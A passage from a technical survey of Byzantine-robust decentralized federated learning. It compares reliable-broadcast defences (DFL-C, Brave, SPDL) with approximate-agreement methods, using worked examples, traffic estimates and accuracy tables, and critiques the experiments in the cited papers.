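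where the sum covers the updates in the set. A node that misses the set without equivocating keeps 80% of its score, so after three missed rounds it has about half its influence left. It can earn the rest back later. The scores also speed up the agreement itself, since nodes process messages about high-scoring nodes' updates first.

A node caught equivocating gets a score of 0. Li and colleagues call this exclusion permanent, but their formula covers only the past H rounds, so a caught node could return after that. They propose to detect equivocation from signatures or from inconsistent coded fragments of an update.

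All honest nodes must apply this penalty in the same round, or their models will differ. In the four-node example, D's echo of m′ could reach A before A computes its scores but reach C only after C has computed its own. A would then give B's update no weight, while C would count it. Li and colleagues describe no vote on accusations. Nodes could remedy this by attaching the conflicting signed versions to their next updates and applying a penalty only when the evidence is part of an agreed set.

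The slow change in the scores also helps an attacker that behaves well at first. When such a node first sends a poisoned update, it still has at least 80% of its previous weight. Even if its later updates add nothing to its score, its weight takes about ten rounds to fall to a tenth. In the backdoor tests, the attackers started in the first round, before they had built up any trust. Li and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the scores to future work.

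### DFL-C with 4 to 13 nodes

Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of DFL-C with that of BALANCE, in which each node accepts only models close to its own. The next table gives the results for ten nodes and a small image classifier. The Byzantine nodes flipped labels and didn't equivocate, so the figures measure resistance to poisoning.

| Data | DFL-C, no attack | DFL-C, attack | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, attack (worst to best node) |
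|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, similar at all nodes | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.86 | 0.82 (0.75–0.87) |
| Clothing images, strongly heterogeneous | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.63 | 0.55 (0.35–0.69) |
| Colour photographs, similar at all nodes | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.55 | 0.51 (0.43–0.56) |
| Colour photographs, strongly heterogeneous | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.43 | 0.36 (0.19–0.48) |

With strongly heterogeneous clothing images, DFL-C leads BALANCE by 13 points under attack and by about 6 points without one. Part of the lead probably comes from the number of models each node uses. A BALANCE node received models from only five neighbours, at most one of them Byzantine, while a DFL-C node used an agreed set from the whole network. A fairer test would give BALANCE all-to-all links too. The best BALANCE node also did about as well as DFL-C (0.69 against 0.683), so DFL-C mostly helped nodes that would otherwise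 have done worse.

The number of attackers is uncertain. Li and colleagues say that up to ⌈n/3⌉ nodes were Byzantine, which is four when n is ten, but their guarantees hold for at most three. For the other network sizes they list (4, 7 and 13), ⌈n/3⌉ also exceeds the limit by one.

A fourth Byzantine node out of ten can break this defence. One of the four can send one version of its model to three honest nodes and another version to the other three. The Byzantine nodes then send each group echoes and ready messages for the version it received. Each group counts seven echoes and seven ready messages for its version, so the two groups accept different models. If the four Byzantine nodes stay silent instead, the six honest nodes never collect seven echoes and training stops. Nodes that only flip labels cause neither failure, although they could supply four of the seven updates in a set.

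The time needed to agree depended mainly on model size. It was tens of milliseconds for models the size of the small classifier, and seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with local training time. That is clearly true for their Raspberry Pi computers, on which a round of training took one to four hours. But on machines with graphics processors, a training session took 3 to 10 seconds, so agreeing on a large model could take longer than training it.

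### Committing to a model before the comparison

Brave, the system by Xu and colleagues, also gives all honest nodes an identical model, but it tries to keep each node's own model secret. A node that never shows its model could change it partway through a round, for example by claiming a value of 5 while the others check for outliers and then contributing 1,000 to the sum. Brave prevents this with a *commitment*, a published number that binds the node to its model without revealing it.

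For each parameter w, the node picks a secret random number r and publishes

C(w, r) = g^w h^r

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic takes place in a large finite group. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 4 and h = 9. To commit to w = 3 with r = 5, the node publishes 4³ · 9⁵, which leaves a remainder of 6. Nobody can tell from the 6 that w is 3, because w = 2 with r = 1 gives 6 as well. In a group this small, a cheat could find the second pair and change its story. In a large one, finding it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which no efficient method is known on ordinary computers.

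A commitment alone doesn't prevent equivocation, since a Byzantine node could send different commitments to different nodes. Brave therefore distributes the commitments by a voting protocol that delivers the same message to every honest node. A node then can't use one model with some nodes and a different model with others, because they all check its messages against the same commitment.

The nodes then exchange models masked with random numbers and work out, for each parameter, which of any two models has the higher value. They compute a trimmed mean by dropping the f highest and f lowest values and averaging the rest. The product of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the two values, so the nodes can check the published total against the original commitments without seeing any individual model. If the check fails, they test each contribution separately to identify the node responsible.

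The masking appears to leak more than Xu and colleagues intend. To compare two models, the other nodes receive both values with the same masks added. If the values are 5 and 8 and the masks add up to 20, the nodes receive 25 and 28, which reveals the exact difference of 3 as well as the order. Together with the published total, the differences seem to be enough to reconstruct every model. This leak affects only the privacy claim, because the defence against equivocation doesn't depend on secrecy.

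Brave requires n > 3f + 2, slightly more nodes than reliable broadcast needs, because the two nodes whose models are being compared can't help confirm the result. With ten nodes, it tolerates two Byzantine ones. In tests with ten nodes, two of which added strong random noise to their models, accuracy on handwritten digits was 53% without Brave and 97% with it. On colour photographs, accuracy was 10% without Brave and 62% with it, compared with 64% when there was no attack. With four Byzantine nodes out of ten, label flipping could prevent training from converging. All nodes had the same kind of data, which is the most favourable case for dropping extreme values. Xu and colleagues report no running times and list reducing Brave's complexity as future work.

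### Comparing signed messages

Nodes can also detect equivocation after the fact by forwarding the signed messages they receive and checking whether two from the same sender and round conflict.

Wu and colleagues designed such a system for connected vehicles, which share distance readings over radio links that lose many messages. Each vehicle sends its own message along with a record of the messages it has received, so a vehicle that missed a transmission can learn about it later. In their example, vehicle 3 sends different values to vehicles 1 and 2. Vehicle 2 notices the conflict when it receives the record from vehicle 1. The reply to vehicle 1 gets lost, so vehicle 1 discovers the conflict a round later. Once a vehicle finds a conflict, it treats the equivocator's data as missing.

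In simulations, the time until every vehicle had a complete record rose from 105 milliseconds with 4 vehicles to 5.2 seconds with 32. The larger network also lost about 80% of its messages, compared with 35% in the smaller one, so its size isn't the only reason for the delay.

For such a check, training nodes could forward signed *hashes* instead of whole models. Hashes are short fingerprints that almost certainly differ if the models differ. If 100 nodes all send models to one another, and each forwards 100 signed hashes of about 100 bytes to the other 99, the hashes total about 0.1 gigabytes, roughly the size of one copy of ResNet-50.

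This approach can detect an attack too late. If a node averages a model before the conflicting hash arrives, the attack has already affected that node's own model, which may have passed the effect on to others. The nodes can exclude the equivocator from later rounds, but an attacker with a supply of new identities could repeat the attack with each one. Reliable broadcast avoids late detection by making nodes wait before they use a model, and it resolves the conflict even if nobody can prove who caused it.

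### The same bad model for everyone

A Byzantine node that follows the broadcast protocol can still send a poisoned model, and the protocol will deliver it to every honest node. If four honest nodes hold 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the Byzantine node broadcasts 1,000, every honest node has the same five numbers. They all get 204 if they take the average and 10 if they take the median. The nodes still need a robust aggregation rule, as a server would, but rules that failed when each node saw only its own neighbours' messages become useful again.

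Li and colleagues tested this by running DFL-C's agreement protocol with plain averaging in place of the trust scores. Under equivocation, this version performed about as well as server-based training. Under label flipping, it did clearly worse than DFL-C, and a backdoor attack was much more successful against it in the first round. Both versions used the same agreement protocol, so the trust scores explain the difference.

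The results in *SPDL* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) are harder to interpret. Nodes in this system exchange gradients directly and vote only on the combined result. A randomly chosen leader applies Krum to the gradients it received and proposes the outcome. The other nodes run Krum on the gradients they received, and sign a vote for the proposal if it is close enough to their own result. If the proposal gets 2f + 1 votes, all nodes apply it.

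With 20 nodes learning handwritten digits, SPDL converged when 30% of the nodes were Byzantine, while two simpler schemes failed at 10%. But the simpler schemes had neither Krum nor the vote, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this comparison. SPDL also doesn't prevent equivocation while nodes exchange gradients. A Byzantine node could send one gradient to the leader and different ones to the others, so that Krum picks different gradients at different nodes and the vote fails. The nodes would then have to abandon the round after a timeout, so this attack would slow training rather than reduce accuracy. Xu, Zou and colleagues don't test it.

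### Links, identities and traffic

Reliable broadcast assumes that every node has a link to every other. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) shows how to run it on sparser networks by adding Dolev's forwarding method. A node trusts a forwarded message once copies arrive along f + 1 routes that share no intermediate nodes, since at most f of those routes can contain a Byzantine node. This requires a vertex connectivity of at least 2f + 1, which rules out the dumbbell.

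The nodes also need a membership list, because an attacker that could invent extra nodes could send as many echoes as it wanted. In SPDL, a new node must therefore register its public key with the others before it can join.

*Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) cites a proof by Dolev and Reischuk that any deterministic protocol needs on the order of n² messages for one broadcast in the worst case. Xu and colleagues assume that communication grows only linearly with n, which a deterministic protocol can't achieve in the worst case. The variants in *Optimistic Reliable Broadcast in Three Steps* (2026) reduce the number of steps, but the number of messages is still quadratic. In DFL-C every node broadcasts in every round, so each node sends on the order of n² messages per round and the whole network sends on the order of n³. Going from 4 to 13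 nodes multiplies n³ by about 34.

For large models, the size of the messages matters more than their number. If every message contains the full value, one broadcast among n nodes generates traffic on the order of n² times the size of that value, according to the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2020). Nodes can reduce this traffic by sending coded fragments from which the others reconstruct the model. With Locher and Shoup's protocol, the traffic for one broadcast is about 1.5n times the size of the model, plus a term that is negligible for large models.

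The next table applies these figures to one round in which every node shares a model of 100 megabytes, roughly the size of ResNet-50.

| Method | Total traffic, 10 nodes | Total traffic, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip with five neighbours | 5 GB | 50 GB |
| Sending the model directly to every node | 9 GB | 990 GB |
| Reliable broadcast, full model in every value and echo message | 99 GB | 100,000 GB |
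| Reliable broadcast, Locher and Shoup's protocol | 15 GB | 1,500 GB |

With coding, reliable broadcast needs only about one and a half times the traffic of sending every model directly to every node. But at 100 nodes, that is still 30 times the traffic of gossip with five neighbours, and voting on the common subset adds more. Li and colleagues claim that DFL-C is practical mainly for small networks, up to the 13 nodes they tested.

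## Defence by repeated rounds of approximate agreement

Ensuring that every node receives identical messages takes a lot of traffic, and training may not need it. Honest nodes can instead tolerate a Byzantine node sending each of them a different message, and repeat a robust averaging step until their models are as close as required.

Suppose three honest nodes hold 0, 5 and 10, a fourth node is Byzantine, and all four are linked to one another. Each honest node drops the highest and lowest of its four values and averages the other two.

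| Honest node holds | Byzantine node sends | Values left | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 and 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 and 10 | 7.5 |

The spread halves from 10 to 5 even though the Byzantine node sent three different values. No other messages from it could have left the spread above 5, because each new value must lie between 2.5, the average of the two lowest honest values, and 7.5, the average of the two highest. After ten rounds the honest nodes are within 0.01 of one another.

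The attacker can still influence the value the nodes agree on. If it sends 100 to everyone, all three nodes immediately agree on 7.5, which is 2.5 above the honest average.

### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define a task called *averaging agreement* that makes both demands precise. The honest nodes start with vectors x_i and finish with vectors y_i. Let Δ be the *diameter* of a set of vectors, the largest distance between any two of them, and let x̄ and ȳ be the honest averages before and after. For every whole number N that the user chooses, the protocol must ensure

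Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2^N

‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C Δ(x)

For protocols that use random choices, the squared versions must hold in expectation. The constant C must not depend on N, so requiring closer agreement must not let the average drift without limit. Repeated averaging can achieve this if each round moves the average by at most a fixed multiple of the current diameter. The diameter shrinks geometrically, so the bound on each movement does too, and the total movement stays bounded.

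In the example with four nodes, C is 1/3. The worst case is honest values of 0, 0 and 10, where the attacker can bring everyone to 0, a third of the spread below the honest average. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, no method with synchronized rounds can achieve a C below f/h, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes and h the number of honest ones. This bound is also 1/3 here, so no such method can achieve a lower C than trimming.

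### Why the results may leave the convex hull

Older definitions of approximate agreement require every result to lie in the *convex hull* of the honest vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. For single numbers this is just the honest range, and four nodes can manage it. Models have many parameters, and there the requirement becomes prohibitive. Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, considers nodes that remember only their current vector from round to round. With d parameters, they need

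n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1

For example, suppose four nodes are training a model with two parameters. Honest nodes A, B and C hold (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Byzantine node D sends each of them a copy of that node's own vector. A can't rule out that B is Byzantine, so it must stay on the line segment between (0, 0) and (0, 1). It can't rule out that C is Byzantine either, so it must also stay on the segment between (0, 0) and (1, 0). The only point on both segments is (0, 0), so A can't move. B and C can't move for the same reason, so the three never agree.

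Five nodes would be enough for two parameters and one Byzantine node, since *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (2013) shows that the bound is tight when all nodes are linked. Without synchronized rounds, the bound rises to (d + 4)f + 1. Each further parameter adds a corner where the attacker can hold a group of f nodes in place. ResNet-50 has about 23 million parameters, so tolerating a single Byzantine node would take about 23 million nodes. More elaborate protocols reduce this number only slightly, because they still need more than (d + 1)f nodes.

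Averaging agreement doesn't require nodes to stay inside the convex hull of the honest vectors. If A, B and C trim each parameter separately, as in the first example, they move to (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which halves their diameter. But if A had been the Byzantine node, all the honest vectors would have been on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and B would have moved 0.35 away from it. Averaging agreement permits such errors as long as the honest average moves by no more than a fixed multiple of the diameter. For neural networks, staying inside the hull offers little protection anyway, because the average of two good models can be a bad one, as in the dumbbell runs.

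### From averaging to learning and back

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement is equivalent to a problem they call *collaborative learning*. A method solves this problem if it meets two conditions for any small δ. The honest models must finish within about δ of one another, and the gradient of the average honest error at the average honest model must have length at most about (1 + δ)CK. K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' gradients at the same model, so it measures how much the honest nodes' data differ.

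To train a model with averaging agreement, all nodes start from the same model. In step t, each node computes a gradient on its own data, and the nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients with N = log₂ t, rounded up. Each node updates its model using its result. The nodes then run averaging agreement on the models with N = 1, so that the small differences left after each step don't accumulate. During training, the agreement on gradients has to become tighter, and the batches of examples have to grow until the noise in the gradients is small.

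Conversely, nodes that have only a learning method can use it to average their vectors x_j. Node j uses ½‖θ − x_j‖² as its training error, so its gradient at a model θ is θ − x_j. Any two nodes' gradients then differ by exactly the difference between their vectors, so K equals the diameter Δ(x). The average gradient is θ − x̄, which is small only when θ is near the honest average x̄. Learning with constant C therefore yields averaging with a constant only slightly above C.

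Limits on averaging are therefore also limits on learning. When messages can arrive arbitrarily late, no averaging method has a C below 2f/h, so no learning method can guarantee a gradient shorter than about 2fK/h. The equivalence concerns only worst-case guarantees, though, and a short gradient doesn't ensure an accurate model. K also covers every possible model, including ones that training never comes near, so it may be very large for a neural network.

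### Minimum-diameter averaging

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for averaging agreement, and neither needs synchronized rounds. In *minimum-diameter averaging*, a node waits for q vectors, finds the subset of q − f vectors with the smallest diameter, and adopts their average. A Byzantine vector can be selected only if it is close to the honest vectors selected with it, so a false vector tailored to one node can't shift that node's vector far.

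The algorithm needs at least 6f + 1 nodes. If q equals the number of honest nodes, the constant in the theorem simplifies to

C = f(3h − 2f) / (h(h − 5f))

When nearly all nodes are honest, this is close to 3f/h, only one and a half times the theoretical minimum. But finding the tightest subset takes exponential time. With q = 90 and f = 10, there are 5.7 trillion subsets to compare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that each node instead discard the f vectors farthest from its own. This is fast and has about the same constant for large q, but needs 7f + 1 nodes.

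Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, found that the nodes may never agree if they take the geometric median of the selected vectors instead of the mean. Suppose four honest nodes hold 0, four hold 10, and there are two Byzantine nodes. One sends 0 to the low group only, and the other sends 10 to the high group only. Each honest node then has nine values and keeps eight. Every choice of eight has the same diameter, 10, so a low node may keep five zeros and three tens, and a high node the reverse, which leaves their medians at 0 and 10.

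| Rule applied to the eight values | Low group moves to | High group moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 10 |

Neither Byzantine node equivocates here. Each sends a single value to half of the network and nothing to the other half. The proof by Cambus and colleagues allows this, but full reliable broadcast would not.

### Trimmed mean over reliable broadcast

The other algorithm tolerates more Byzantine nodes but needs more communication. Every node sends its vector by reliable broadcast, and an additional exchange ensures that any two honest nodes have at least n − f vectors in common. Each node then applies the trimmed mean, dropping the f smallest and f largest values, and repeats the process.

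This works with 3f + 1 nodes, the fewest possible, and its constant is C = 4f/√h. The next table shows the results of both formulas, along with the minimum for any method that allows late messages.

| Nodes | Byzantine nodes | C, minimum-diameter averaging | C, trimmed mean | Minimum possible C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
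| 100 | 10 | 0.69 | 4.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30 | no guarantee | 14 | 0.86 |

With a constant of 14, the theorem allows the honest average to end up 14 diameters from where it started. So when almost a third of the nodes are Byzantine, the trimmed mean still brings the honest nodes together, but it guarantees little about what they agree on.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that with synchronized rounds, minimum-diameter averaging needs only 4f + 1 nodes and the trimmed mean only 2f + 1. The ring argument of Fischer and colleagues implies that 2f + 1 nodes can be enough only if the nodes use signatures or a channel that prevents equivocation.

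### What the rounds cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared the speed of both algorithms with that of plain averaging in which every node also sends to every other, using ten nodes and allowing for one Byzantine node. A simplified version of minimum-diameter averaging for similar data, which skips the agreement on gradients, slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7. The slowdown was almost three times as large in the full version for heterogeneous data. The trimmed mean was slower by slightly more than a factor of ten, and its version for heterogeneous data took twice as long as the simplified one. Small models slowed down the most, because the extra rounds congested links that plain averaging had left partly idle.

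In a separate run, seven nodes trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and both algorithms followed much the same learning curve as plain averaging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe no attack in these tests, so the results show only overhead and performance among honest nodes.

In theory, the number of rounds must increase as training proceeds. With ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, minimum-diameter averaging needs up to 14 rounds to agree on gradients at step 1,000, and two more to bring the models together. For a 100-megabyte model, that step would generate up to 144 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 5 gigabytes for one round of gossip with five neighbours.

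### How close the result is to the honest average

The constant C describes the worst case for a given diameter. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) measures error relative to how ambiguous the received vectors are. Any n − f of the vectors might be the honest ones, so the paper averages every subset of that size and finds the smallest ball containing all these averages. The *approximation ratio* is the distance from a rule's result to the true honest average, divided by the radius of that ball. With synchronized rounds and fewer than a quarter of the nodes Byzantine, minimum-diameter averaging has a ratio of at most 3.8, regardless of the number of parameters.

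A low ratio doesn't make a result sensible. If the honest values are 0, 5 and 10 and the Byzantine node sends 100 to everyone, the averages of three values range from 5 to 38.3. The centre of that range, 21.7, has a ratio of 1, which is the best any rule can guarantee, but it is more than twice the highest honest value. Minimum-diameter averaging would pick 0, 5 and 10 and return 5, the honest average.

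For the geometric median, Cambus and colleagues propose a *hyperbox* rule. Each node trims each parameter to an interval that must lie within the honest range, intersects the resulting box with one around all the possible medians, and moves to the middle of the overlap. The rule tolerates just under a third of nodes being Byzantine, and each round halves the largest difference in any parameter. Its ratio, measured against the honest geometric median, is at most 2√d. With one Byzantine node out of ten, they report that the rule could exceed 78% accuracy in every setting, but the Byzantine node sent everyone the same sign-reversed gradient, so the experiments did not test equivocation.

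Since 2√d is about 9,600 for ResNet-50, such a guarantee means little for a large model. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, improve it for the average. They compare how closely a rule can approximate the honest average under different requirements on where its result may lie:

| Requirement | No rule can guarantee a ratio below | Ratio of a known rule |
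|---|---|---|
| If all nodes are honest and agree, keep their vector | 1 | 1 |
| If all honest nodes agree, keep their vector | 2 | 2 (minimum-diameter averaging) |
| Keep each parameter within its honest range | √(½ · min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d)) | 2√min(n, d) (one round of the trimmed mean) |
| Stay in the convex hull | 2d | about 2d |

With ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, a rule that keeps every parameter within the range of the honest nodes' values can now guarantee a ratio of 6.3 for a model of any size. No such rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.1. Requiring the result to lie in the convex hull is the strictest requirement, and it gives by far the weakest guarantee about the average.

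These results apply to a single aggregation step by a server. Cambus and colleagues extend them to networks without a server by having the nodes first agree exactly on the set of vectors, which takes more work than approximate agreement.

In their experiments, also with a server, accuracy depended heavily on how similar the machines' data was. Ten machines classified handwritten digits, and the attackers among them reversed the signs of their gradients. When all the machines had similar data, minimum-diameter averaging and a box rule for the average both passed 90% accuracy, even with three attackers. When each machine had only two of the digits, one attacker reduced their accuracy to 82% and 76% respectively. With two attackers, minimum-diameter averaging became unstable and the box rule fell to 57%, and with three both failed. When the machines exchanged models instead of gradients, a single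 attacker stopped minimum-diameter averaging from converging even on similar data. The centre of the ball has the best possible ratio but took 40,000 rounds to pass 77% with no attacker, so the ratio is a poor predictor of accuracy.

### The price of a complete network

Both algorithms of El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every node can send messages to every other node. In the first example, removing the link between the nodes at 0 and 10 would leave each of them with three values, and only one after trimming the lowest and highest. The Byzantine node could then send 0 to the node at 0 and 10 to the node at 10, and neither node's value would ever change.

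Nodes on a well-connected sparse network can imitate the missing links with Dolev's forwarding method, but this multiplies the traffic. Repeated robust gossip needs no forwarding. However, the drift bound of Gaucher and colleagues grows as the spectral gap shrinks, so it gives no single constant C for all sparse networks. A complete network avoids that problem, but the number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes, and every round of agreement uses every link.
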